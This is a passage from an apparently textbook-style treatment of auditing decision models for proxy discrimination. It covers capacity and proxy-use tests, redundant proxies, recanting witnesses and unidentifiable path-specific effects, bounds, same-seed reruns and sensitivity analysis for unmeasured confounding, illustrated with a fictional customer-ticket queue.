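The auditor has to choose how large the regions should be. Small regions catch small pockets but produce more false alarms, and the highest of many noisy estimates of the group's share will tend to be too high. Sharma therefore recommends comparing a lower confidence bound with the threshold. Auditors also often have only estimates of who belongs to the group. If these average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members, a region that is really 95 percent members will appear to be 86 percent. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, but not if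 the estimates come from the feature under test. For example, an auditor who guesses customers' wealth from their postcodes can't use those guesses to test whether postcode is a proxy for wealth.

Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research. Upstart has patents pending on some of the methods and a commercial interest in them. The organisation running the test chooses B, so a lender could set it high enough to clear a feature it wants to keep. An outside auditor can guard against this by asking for the highest Bayes factor found for each feature instead of a list of passes and failures. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features, so it can miss complex proxies.

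### Searching a model for proxies in use

A capacity test never looks at the model. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, search inside the model for proxies that it actually uses. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate computation and everything else. A program has proxy use if some intermediate computation meets two conditions:

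- *Association.* Its result and the protected variable predict each other. The measure is a form of mutual information that runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect proxy.
- *Influence.* Its result matters to the decision. The measure is the probability that the decision changes when the result for one person is replaced with the result for another person chosen at random.

The prediction has to work in both directions because otherwise the test would flag almost every model. A customer's whole shopping history may reveal that she is pregnant, but a shop might use only a part unrelated to pregnancy.

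Their example of a masked proxy shows why they look inside the model. A retailer infers pregnancy from purchases and advertises baby products to pregnant customers. To hide this, it also sends the advertisements to people it knows will ignore them. Receiving the advertisements no longer correlates with pregnancy, but the program still contains a step that infers who is pregnant.

The algorithm calculates both measures for every intermediate computation in the program and reports those whose measures exceed chosen limits. A person then decides which are acceptable. For example, Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict whether students' grades would suffer and found that low study time was a proxy for alcohol use. They considered this acceptable because studying clearly affects grades. They were more concerned about a model of contraceptive use in Indonesia, in which a combination of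 young age, low education and few children was a proxy for religion.

Their most useful result on replacement comes from the Adult data, where they trained a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions, to predict income without access to marital status. The search found that the tree used relationship status, which is nearly the same thing. When they deleted that feature and retrained the tree, the search found a new proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. The replacement is not evidence of pursuit, because marital status helps predict income, just as wealth helps predict renewals.

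*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, applied the method to the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US court case about firefighters. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with minority status, but its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The differences are small, but they show how combining parts of a decision can make an association look weaker.

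To check that the search worked, Datta and colleagues inserted a tree that predicted alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted grades. The search found it every time. They had already proved that the algorithm finds every proxy that fits their definition, so this result was certain if the software was correct. The test gives little evidence about proxies that take other forms.

The method assumes that the model's owner provides the program and accurate data and does not try to evade detection. It needs this cooperation because its definition of proxy use depends on how the program is written, and an owner could rewrite the same model so that no single step computes the proxy. Datta and colleagues define proxy use this way because, as they prove, no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. The search can also miss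 many weak proxies that matter only together, and it does not cover neural networks, which can spread redundant information across many internal units.

### How redundant proxies escape single-feature tests

A short calculation shows how much single-feature tests can miss. Suppose a model tries to estimate a forbidden variable Z, such as wealth, that has variance 1. It has n proxies, and each of them equals Z plus its own independent noise with variance 0.25. The proxies are equally good, so the best linear estimate gives them all the same weight w. Its average squared error is:

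(1 − nw)² + 0.25nw²

The first term is the error from responding to Z too weakly or too strongly, and the second is the error from the noise. The total error is smallest when w = 4/(1 + 4n).

If an auditor raises one proxy by one unit and holds the others fixed, the estimate rises by w. If Z rises by one unit, all the proxies rise, and the estimate rises by nw.

| Number of proxies | Effect of one proxy | Joint effect | Joint effect after deleting one and refitting |
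|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.988 | 0.987 |

Suppose the company allows no feature to have an effect greater than 0.1. A model with two proxies fails, but one with twenty passes, even though it follows wealth almost perfectly. Any model with ten or more proxies would pass.

Deleting proxies doesn't help much either. With two proxies, removing one without refitting the model cuts the joint effect in half, to 0.444. Refitting raises the weight on the remaining proxy from 0.444 to 0.8, which restores most of the lost effect. With twenty proxies, the company could delete nineteen and refit the model, and the effect would still be 0.8.

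Real proxies often share some of their noise. For example, postcode and home value would both understate the wealth of a rich person who rents a cheap flat. In the extreme case, all the proxies are exact copies, and the joint effect stays at 0.8 however many there are. A training method that spreads the weight evenly would give each of twenty copies an effect of only 0.04, so a single-feature test would miss them just as easily.

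In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson found a similar pattern in real data. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, leaving out those that measured race directly. The protected variable was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The single input most closely associated with this variable had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, but a weighted combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Exempting any one input as legitimate made little difference, because the others still formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

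Single-feature tests can fail completely when a model is not linear. Suppose the ticket model moves a customer to the front of the queue if they have an affluent postcode or an expensive phone. For a customer with both, changing either one alone has no effect because the other is enough. Changing both sends the customer back down the queue.

Combining the single-feature scores can't fix this, because both scores are zero and so are their sum, average and maximum. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) lists further problems with these shortcuts: sums favour large groups, averages hide a few important features among many unimportant ones, and maximums score the whole group by its best single feature. An auditor could detect the rule by starting with a customer who has neither proxy, because adding either one would move that customer to the front. Testing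 both adding and removing proxies is therefore worthwhile.

Another approach is to share the credit among the features. Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta and colleagues developed in 2016, measures the effect of randomising sets of features. As *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) explains, it then gives each feature its Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which an auditor could change the features. In the queue example, postcode and phone would each get half the credit for this customer's place. But if the customer had twenty proxies, each enough on its own to produce that place, each would get only 0.05 and fall below a limit of 0.1, so the auditor still has to check the group's total effect.

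### Forming groups and testing them

An auditor can start a group with features known to be connected to the forbidden variable and features that a single-feature test flags. To find features that reveal the variable only in combination, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict it from the other features. They give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Neither the school nor an applicant's age alone reveals the applicant's sex, but together they do if the applicant is old enough to have attended before the school admitted girls. The second model should be of the same type as the one under audit, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns. Tschantz similarly notes that a linear model would struggle to reconstruct a target that equals the product of two inputs.

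The predictor may ignore a redundant proxy, just as the original model might. If postcode is enough to predict wealth, the predictor may give no weight to device. The auditor should therefore remove the features the predictor relies on, add them to the group, retrain the predictor, and repeat until it can no longer predict wealth.

Permitted features need separate treatment because they can also predict wealth, as contract tier does. The auditor can keep tier in the predictor throughout and look for other features that improve the prediction. Yeom and colleagues use a similar rule. They excuse a proxy if it stops being a proxy when the permitted variable is removed, and if its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the permitted variable's own. The second condition catches a feature that looks harmless by itself but makes the permitted variable more revealing of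 the protected attribute.

The auditor measures reliance on the group by editing all its members at once, as in the earlier test with postcode and phone, and leaving the contract tier unchanged. Copying the new values from a single real customer keeps them consistent with one another. They may still clash with the rest of the ticket, and the odd combination might then cause a change in the model's output.

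A more general version shuffles the grouped fields among customers as a block. The auditor can also retrain the model without the group and see how much accuracy it loses. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) suggests that retraining may be better when groups correlate with each other, because shuffling can mislead. But shuffling measures how much the existing model depends on the group, while retraining shows whether the remaining features can replace it. If the retrained model is almost as accurate, the group may have been irrelevant, or the auditor may have left some proxies out of it. Missing proxies are the more likely explanation if shuffling had a large effect.

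Changing proxies together is harder when they are not separate fields. Weerts and colleagues note that an auditor could easily test whether a hiring model penalises the word "women's" in a résumé, but would find it much harder to change subtle signs of gender in someone's writing style without changing anything else. Auditors of language models constantly face this problem.

### The cost of searching every group

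Checking every possible group quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs but more than a million groups, and the 90 inputs in the crime data form more than 10²⁷ groups. Datta and colleagues' search has the same problem with logistic regression, a common model that adds up weighted inputs, because the number of ways to split the model grows exponentially with its size.

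More tests also mean more false alarms. If an auditor tested a million groups for capacity at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 50,000 would appear to reveal the forbidden variable even if none did. The auditor should retest any group found in a large search, using data that wasn't used to find it.

For linear models, Yeom and colleagues replace the search with an optimisation problem. Each input can contribute anywhere from none to all of its weight in the model, and they look for the most influential combination whose association with the protected attribute meets a chosen minimum. An approximate version took less than a second on their data. It overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model contains no proxy above the chosen limits. This guarantee covers only linear models and linear associations.

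For other models, Weerts and colleagues suggest searches that start with promising combinations and extend only the best ones. These searches save time but can miss a pair like school and age, in which neither feature looks promising alone. An auditor can also start by changing a large group of inputs together and divide the group only if the output changes, but opposite effects within the group can cancel. In the crime model, Yeom and colleagues found a proxy whose variance was 14.5 times that of the model's final output, because other inputs cancelled most of it. An auditor who changed all those inputs together might see little change in the output, so even a group with no overall effect is worth splitting at least once.

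## When the effect cannot be determined even by experiment

No amount of data can determine the size of some path-specific effects. The ticket example has this problem if salespeople promote higher tiers in affluent areas and if the company permits the path from postcode through tier but forbids the direct path.

An effect is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, considered an investigator who knows the causal graph and the result of every possible experiment, including experiments that fix several variables at once. An effect is unidentifiable even for this investigator if two structural causal models share the same graph and the same experimental results but give the effect different values. We assume for now that the graph omits no common causes, so the chance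 terms are independent.

### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues prove that an effect is identifiable if and only if the graph contains no recanting witness. A variable is a recanting witness if a chosen path leads to it from the forbidden variable, and both a chosen path and an unchosen path lead from it to the decision. In the ticket example this variable is postcode, which would need one value on the way to the model and another on the way to the salespeople, like a witness in court who changes their story.

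Their medical example concerns the AIDS drug AZT. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers affect survival directly, but headaches do not. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments cannot answer this because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It must take the value it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival, and the value it would have without AZT for its effect on the prescription. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

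Avin and colleagues also show that every identifiable effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the forbidden variable. An auditor can therefore give wealth one value on its arrow to postcode and another on its arrow to tier. But the auditor can't separate the influence wealth has on the model through postcode from the influence it has on the salespeople through postcode.

Even identifiable effects depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. With a single mediator M between a cause A and an outcome Y, the formula is:

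P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σₘ P(y | a, m) × P(m | a′)

The mediation formula averages the outcomes that occur under a over the mediator values that occur under a′. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that this is correct only if Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′). No study can test this independence, because nobody experiences both a and a′. Structural causal models that assume independent error terms imply it.

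### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows how much a recanting witness can hide. A town has two districts, numbered 0 and 1, and the salespeople in each district sell only the contract with the same number. The ticket model moves a customer to the front of the queue if their contract doesn't match their district. The variables are:

- A = 1 if the customer is wealthy, and 0 if not
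- L = the customer's district
- M = the customer's contract, which copies L
- D = 1 if the customer goes to the front, which happens exactly when L and M differ

A fair coin U stands for everything else that affects where people live. In the first model, L equals U whatever A is, so wealth has no effect on where anyone lives. In the second, L equals U if A is 1 and 1 − U if A is 0, so every customer would live in one district if wealthy and in the other if not.

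Every experiment gives the same results in both models. If someone assigned wealth at random, half of the wealthy customers and half of the others would live in each district. If someone moved customers to a district, their contracts would follow. If someone fixed the contract but not the district, half the customers would go to the front. Fixing wealth as well would not change these results.

Suppose the company forbids the path A → L → D and permits L → M → D. To measure the forbidden effect, the auditor changes A from 0 to 1 for the district that the model sees, but keeps the contract that the customer would have had with A at 0. Writing L(0) and L(1) for the customer's district under each value of A, the outcomes are:

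| Model | U | L(0) | L(1) | M, from L(0) | D, from L(1) and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When A is 0 along every path, D is always 0. The forbidden effect is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. The total effect of wealth is 0 in both models, because real contracts always match real districts. In the second model, the effect along the permitted path exactly cancels the forbidden effect.

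The experiments show how often L(0) is 1 and how often L(1) is 1, but not how often the two differ for the same person. Most effects don't depend on how often they differ, but this one does, because the model compares L(1) with a copy of L(0).

The problem can arise without such perfect balance. In Avin and colleagues' own pair of models, the treatment lowers the probability that the witness equals 1 from two thirds to one third. It changes the witness for everybody in one model, but for only a third of people in the other. The probability they want to identify is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

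### Why individual fairness has the same problem

Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness, defined for individuals, also depends on comparing two versions of the same person. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if the protected attribute has any mediators, an auditor cannot compute the effect this definition uses from observational data and the causal graph alone. This is true even if there are no hidden common causes and the auditor wants the total effect rather than the effect along one path.

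They give the example of a company that sets salaries by performance, but whose executive unconsciously favours men. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let U and V be chance terms:

- performance = −X + U
- salary = X + performance + V

Women perform one point better on average, and the executive's bias gives men one extra point. The two cancel, so every man earns what he would have earned as a woman. Now suppose U counts in the opposite direction for men, so that their performance is −1 − U. Because U follows a bell curve centred on zero, the data look the same. But a man who performs one point above the male average would, as a woman, have performed one point below the female average and earned two points less. Half the men would have earned less as women and half would have earned more, although the average effect is still zero.

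Experiments would not help either, because the two versions respond identically to every intervention. Kusner and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a complete causal model as input. Plečko and Bareinboim object that supplying one could involve "reading the intentions and minds of decision-makers" or gaining access to companies' internal systems.

### Choosing permitted variables that avoid the problem

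A company can sometimes avoid a recanting witness by choosing carefully which variables to permit. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) proposes a method for removing chosen causal effects from text that language models generate, such as descriptions of fictional job applicants. The user lists the permitted variables, and any path that contains at least one of them is permitted. The method can determine the effects along permitted paths if the list is backward closed, which means that if a variable is on the list, so are all of its direct causes that the protected attribute affects.

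In their example, sex affects education, employment and salary, education affects employment and salary, and employment affects salary. A list that contains only education is backward closed, because no other variable in the graph that depends on sex affects education. This list permits the paths from sex through education to salary, whether or not they also pass through employment. A list that contains only employment is not backward closed, because education affects employment and isn't on the list. It would permit the path from education through employment to salary but forbid the direct path from education to salary, which makes education a recanting witness.

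The condition works because it rules out recanting witnesses. If a variable were a recanting witness, a permitted path and a forbidden path would share a route to it and then separate. The forbidden path contains no listed variable, so the permitted path must contain one after the split. Backward closure would then require every earlier variable on that path, back to and including the witness, to be on the list too. But both paths pass through the witness, so both would be permitted, which contradicts the assumption that one is forbidden.

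In the ticket example, a list that contains only contract tier is backward closed until salespeople start targeting affluent postcodes. The company can then restore closure by adding postcode to the list, but that would permit the model to favour affluent postcodes directly. It could also stop this targeting, which would remove the arrow from postcode to tier for new contracts.

Backward closure is sufficient but not necessary for identifying the effect. If the model did not use postcode directly, every path through postcode would also pass through tier and be permitted. Postcode would then need only one value, so the effect would be identifiable even though the list would still fail the backward closure test.

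### Asking a broader question or accepting a range

An auditor who can't separate two paths can often measure them together. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a US trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. Researchers expected the workshops to improve mental health by helping people find jobs. But the workshops might also increase people's confidence, which could affect both their job prospects and their mental health. Confidence would then be a recanting witness for the workshops' effect on mental health through employment.

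Steen and Vansteelandt suggest measuring either the combined effect through confidence and employment or only the effect through employment that does not involve confidence, both of which are identifiable. They cite a study of HIV treatment in Nigeria that took the second approach, measuring the treatment's effect through patients' adherence but excluding changes in adherence caused by the drugs' toxicity. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to cases where nobody has recorded the witness.

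In the ticket example, the auditor could report the combined effect of wealth through postcode, including the part that passes through the salespeople. In the linear version this is 1.2 points, of which 0.8 come directly and 0.4 through tier. But the auditor can't tell from the combined effect whether the model broke the company's rule, because the rule treats the two parts differently. In the two-district example, the combined effect is 0 in both models.

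Another option is to calculate every value of the effect that fits the data. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this by sorting people into types according to how they would respond to a change. The two-district example has four types: people who would always live in district 0, those who would always live in district 1, those who would live in district 1 only if wealthy, and those who would live there only if not wealthy. In the data, half of each wealth group lives in each district, so the last two types must be equally common. The forbidden effect is the combined share of these two types, whose district depends on wealth, and any value from 0 to 1 fits the data.

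Other data give tighter bounds. Suppose that 90 percent of wealthy customers but only 10 percent of the others live in district 1. For at least 80 percent of people, the district they live in must then depend on their wealth. The forbidden effect is therefore between 0.8 and 1, which would be enough to establish a violation.

Wu and colleagues find the lowest and highest possible effects with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and prove that no narrower bounds would be valid without further assumptions. In one simulation with a recanting witness, the true effect was 0.1793 and their bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.2605 and 0.2656. In another simulation, which also had a hidden common cause and measured effects for people with particular characteristics, the bounds were always 1 apart and could not show whether the effect was positive or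 negative.

They treat a decision as discriminatory if the whole range lies beyond a chosen limit, as fair if the whole range lies within it, and as uncertain otherwise. On the Adult income data, with a limit of 0.1, their bounds imply discrimination in four of eight groups of people, fairness in one and uncertainty in three. An auditor who uses bounds may therefore have to report that the data are inconclusive.

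The calculation can also become very large. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes has 2³² possible response types, more than four billion. But if a recanting witness is the only obstacle, only the witness needs to be divided into types. Continuous variables must first be put into categories, and Wu and colleagues reduced every variable they used from the Adult data to two values.

### Changing the definition of the effect

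Some researchers replace the unidentifiable effect with a related one they can measure. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) treat a cause as a set of components that someone could change separately. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a placebo trial. Taking a drug involves both its chemical ingredients and the knowledge of being treated, and a placebo separates the two. No patient has to be both treated and untreated, so a future trial could test the predicted effect directly.

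This approach needs components that act on separate paths. In a drug trial, side effects can reveal who received the drug, so some researchers use placebos that imitate them. It is much harder to imagine a job-search workshop with one part that affects only employment and another that affects only mental health. Robins and colleagues also prove that the effects they define stay closely connected to the usual nested counterfactuals except when there is a recanting witness. That exception is the case that concerns the auditor, so the new definition may describe a different effect from the original one.

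For the ticket model, separate components are easy to imagine, because the auditor can edit the postcode field that the model reads without changing the address that the salespeople visit. But the auditor doesn't know which postcode to enter, since nobody knows where this particular customer would have lived if wealthy. Copying the postcode of a randomly chosen wealthy customer can give a misleading answer. In the two-district example, the copied district would differ from the customer's own half the time, so the measured effect would be 0.5 in both models, even though wealth has no effect in the first.

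Recanting-twin effects, which the statistician Iván Díaz introduced in 2023, correct this fault. They also replace one of the witness's two values with a random draw, called the twin, but they use it on both sides of the comparison. In the two-district example, the contract comes from a randomly chosen customer who isn't wealthy, and the auditor compares the model's decision when the district is L(1) with its decision when the district is L(0). Each district differs from the random contract half the time, so the effect is 0. A recanting-twin effect is always 0 if the path affects no one, which makes it a better test than a single random draw.

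The reverse is not true, because the recanting-twin effect is also 0 in the second model, where the forbidden path changes the decision for every customer. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, tested how often the recanting-twin effects disagree with the original ones by simulating 320 combinations of settings in each of several scenarios. When all the variables were continuous, the two had opposite signs in 8.1 percent of settings for the path through the witness alone, and in 18.8 percent for the path through the witness and then the mediator. The ranking of the paths differed in 37.5 percent of settings. Disagreement was more common in most of the other scenarios.

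Le and colleagues found that rankings disagreed more often when the witness's two values were negatively correlated across people. No experiment can measure this correlation, which is −1 in the second model. They also found that a leftover term in the recanting-twin calculation, which indicates that a recanting witness is present, did not predict disagreement. For yes-or-no outcomes, they derived limits on how far the two effects can differ, which an auditor could report alongside the estimate.

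The two kinds of effect are equal when the outcome model is linear and the witness and the mediator do not interact, as in the ticket formula that adds points for postcode and tier. They have the same sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction. The two-district model violates both conditions, because its decision depends only on whether district and contract match.

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes another definition that works with or without a recanting witness. It objects that under the usual definition, recording an additional variable can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable, although more information ought to help. But the additional variable also lets the researcher ask a more detailed question. An auditor who never records postcodes avoids the recanting witness but cannot separate the path through the salespeople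 from the direct one.

### Assuming more about the equations

The auditor can keep the original question if they make stronger assumptions about how people respond. Avin and colleagues note that recanting witnesses cause no difficulty in linear models, and Makhlouf and colleagues explain that anyone who knows such a model's coefficients can determine any counterfactual in it. If wealth adds 0.8 to everyone's postcode score, the auditor knows both scores for every customer and can use one for the model and the other for the salespeople. The forbidden effect through postcode is then 0.8. But this works only if wealth affects everyone's postcode score equally, which is unlikely.

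A weaker assumption is monotonicity, which here means that wealth never moves anyone from district 1 to district 0. When 90 percent of wealthy customers and 10 percent of the others live in district 1, the range is 0.8 to 1 without monotonicity and exactly 0.8 with it. When each group is evenly split between the districts, monotonicity narrows the range from the full 0 to 1 to exactly 0. Monotonicity excludes the second model by assumption, even though both models fit the data equally well.

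When backward closure fails, Okanović and colleagues assume that people keep their rank. For example, a woman whose education is at the 70th percentile for women with her background would have been at the 70th percentile for men if she had been a man. This assumption also excludes the second model, in which wealth can reverse people's order. An auditor who relies on the assumption should explain why the order would stay the same. There is little reason to expect this if some people would spend new wealth on a city flat and others on a house in the country.

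### Rerunning a program with the same random seed

If a program produces the recanting witness, an auditor may be able to observe both of its values, which people who study patients or customers cannot do. Programs usually get their random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the others. Running the program again with the same seed repeats the same chance events, so the seed corresponds to the coin U.

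Suppose that the ticket company uses a language model to summarise each customer's record. The summary goes to a second program that estimates how urgent the problem is, and both the summary and the urgency estimate go to the ticket sorter. The company permits the record's signs of wealth to affect priority through the urgency estimate but not through the sorter's own reading of the summary. The summary is then a recanting witness. The auditor can measure the forbidden effect as follows:

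1. Run the summariser on the original record and save the summary and the seed.
2. Change the signs of wealth in the record and run the summariser again with the same seed.
3. Give the original summary to the urgency program.
4. Give the sorter the new summary together with the urgency estimate from step 3.
5. Compare the resulting priority with the original one, using the same seeds for the later programs too.

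Repeating this over many records and seeds gives the average effect. If the two-district models were programs, the procedure would return 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Researchers already use this method on simulated populations. Okanović and colleagues calculated the true effects in their simulations from a million random draws, using each draw in both the factual and the counterfactual world. Wu and colleagues similarly obtained the true values for their simulations by running the complete causal model.

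The procedure requires a seed that controls all the randomness in the program. A company that offers access only through a website may not let the auditor set one, and the auditor then has to use bounds instead. If the program always chooses the most likely output, it has no randomness and needs no seed.

The result also depends on how the program uses its random numbers. Suppose the summariser labels half of all tickets "urgent" and half "routine", taking the first label on a list if the random number is below 0.5 and the second otherwise. If the list is always in the same order, wealth has no effect on the label for a given seed, but if the program reverses the list for wealthy customers, wealth changes the label for every seed, even though both labels remain equally common in each group. The procedure gives the correct effect for each program, but the difference comes from a detail of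 the code that may have nothing to do with the model's goal. An auditor can check for this by repeating the test with another way of turning random numbers into outputs. If the effect changes a lot, the bounds are more informative than any single figure.

The same-seed argument covers the parts of an audit where the paths separate inside software. These include summaries and scores that one program passes to another, the intermediate steps of a model that the auditor can run, and simulated environments whose random events the auditor can replay. The argument also applies to experiments that replace a network's internal activations with those from another run. It doesn't cover the path from wealth to postcode, because nobody can rerun a customer's life with a different income. It also doesn't cover what real customers do after a long wait, because the auditor can replay the ranking but not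 the customer's reaction.

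## Allowing for hidden common causes

The causal graphs considered so far include every common cause of the variables in them, but a graph of real customers will almost always leave some out. Suppose the ticket company doesn't record its customers' home region, the part of the country where they grew up. People from a prosperous region are more likely to be wealthy, and they may also be more likely to own an expensive phone simply because their friends do. Home region is then an unmeasured confounder, which makes the link between wealth and device look like an effect of wealth when part of it isn't.

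### Where confounding enters an audit

The forbidden effect through device depends on how much wealth changes the device and how much the device changes priority. If the auditor can run the model, confounding by home region distorts only the estimate of the first, because home region can't influence the inputs the auditor chooses when estimating the second.

An auditor who only has logs loses this protection. Suppose the model reads the ticket text but the logs omit it. If iPhone owners write about urgent faults more often, a comparison of logged priorities will wrongly attribute the text's effect to the phone. Running the model twice on the same text with different phones avoids this mistake.

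Confounding can also affect the link between an agent's actions and their results. In the downstream version of the ticket case, the model makes unhappy customers wait until they leave. But a network outage both lengthens the queue and drives customers away, so the logs could show cancellations after long waits even if waiting had no effect. The company could test whether waiting has an effect by randomising the order of a small share of tickets. It can't randomise wealth, so it needs another method to test the link between wealth and device.

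### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis assumes a given amount of confounding and calculates what the effect would then be. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst raises the assumed strength until the effect disappears, then asks an expert whether confounding that strong is believable.

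Here is an example with new made-up numbers. In the company's data, the device score rises by 0.8 for each unit of wealth. Wealth has a standard deviation of 1, and so do the residuals, the differences between customers' actual device scores and those the regression predicts. The true equation is:

device score = β × wealth + e

Here β is the real effect of wealth, and e covers everything else that affects the device, including home region. Let e have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with wealth. The regression credits wealth with the part of e that moves with it, so:

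- observed slope = β + ρσ = 0.8
- standard deviation of the residuals = σ√(1 − ρ²) = 1

The second line gives σ = 1/√(1 − ρ²), and substituting this into the first gives:

β = 0.8 − ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

If the model gives 0.5 points of priority for each point of device score, the forbidden effect is half of β.

| Assumed ρ | True slope β | Forbidden effect through device |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
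| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.62 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | −0.09 |

All the rows fit the company's data equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them. The row with a negative ρ shows that confounding can also hide part of an effect, for example if wealthy customers tend to come from regions where people don't care much about phones.

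### Judging whether that strength is plausible

Few people have any intuition about the correlation between wealth and an error term, but its square is easier to judge because it is the share of the variation in wealth that hidden causes account for. If the correlation is 0.62, that share is 39 percent.

Even this describes an extreme case, because the calculation lets hidden causes explain everything about the device that wealth doesn't. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for this kind of analysis, use a formula with two separate strengths. Let R²(wealth) be the share of variation in wealth that the hidden cause explains, and R²(device) the share of the remaining variation in device. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the bias in the slope is:

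bias = √( R²(device) × R²(wealth) / (1 − R²(wealth)) )

Setting R²(device) to 1 reproduces the worked example. A hidden cause that explained only 30 percent of the remaining variation in device would have to explain 68 percent of the variation in wealth to account for the whole slope.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) propose in *Making sense of sensitivity* that these combinations be summarised with a robustness value, the strength at which a hidden cause equally related to both variables would remove the effect. The robustness value here is 54 percent. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that a hidden cause related less strongly than this to one variable would have to be related more strongly to the other to remove the effect.

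The auditor can then look for evidence about home region. If a national survey showed that differences between regions accounted for 10 percent of the variation in wealth, region could bias the slope by at most 0.33, leaving at least 0.47. But parents' wealth and education may also affect both variables. According to Cinelli and colleagues, the auditor only needs to consider the total explanatory power of all the hidden causes, and for these three it might be much closer to 39 percent.

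Another approach is to compare the hidden cause with a measured variable. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less willing to make peace. Attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise knew little about whom they were targeting. A researcher could therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden cause is likely to predict injury as well as gender does.

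In the ticket case, suppose the regression already adjusts for customers' age and still gives the figures above, and that age explains 10 percent of the variation in wealth. A hidden cause just as strong, and unrelated to age, would explain 10/90, or 11 percent, of the remaining variation. It would have to be about 3.5 times as strong as age to explain 39 percent. Many researchers instead use the recorded variable's own figures for the hidden cause. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead because confounding distorts those figures too, and Cinelli and colleagues warn that it can significantly understate the bias.

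Sensitivity analysis still requires judgement. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of domain knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem in causal inference. Researchers often skip sensitivity analysis entirely. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

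### When hidden causes link the proxies

Home region might also affect both postcode and device, which would link the two proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues studied this kind of confounding in the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. They predicted first-year grades from applicants' earlier grades and admission test scores. To make the predictor counterfactually fair, they subtracted the part of each measure that race explained, directly or through the other measure, and predicted from the remainders.

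This works if the remainders are independent of each other. If something unrecorded, such as good teaching, raises both grades and test scores, the regression will overstate how much grades affect test scores. It then subtracts the wrong amounts, and the remainders still contain information about race. Kilbertus and colleagues measured the damage as follows:

1. Train the fair predictor on the assumption that there is no confounding.
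2. Fit a second causal model to the same data, this time giving the remainders a chosen correlation.
3. Use the second model to calculate what each applicant's scores would have been if their race had been different.
4. Give those scores to the predictor and average the squared change in its predictions.

The unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight error in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the last, so the curve is a poor guide to how much confounding the predictor can tolerate.

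They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, when they predicted health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation. With three hidden correlations, they had to search for the worst combination under a chosen limit, because some combinations are mathematically impossible. For example, if one pair is uncorrelated, the other two correlations can't both exceed 0.71.

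In both data sets, the fair predictor scored better at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. This result is weaker than it looks because the fair predictor's score measures how much its predictions change when race changes, while the ordinary predictors' scores measure how far they are from the fair predictor.

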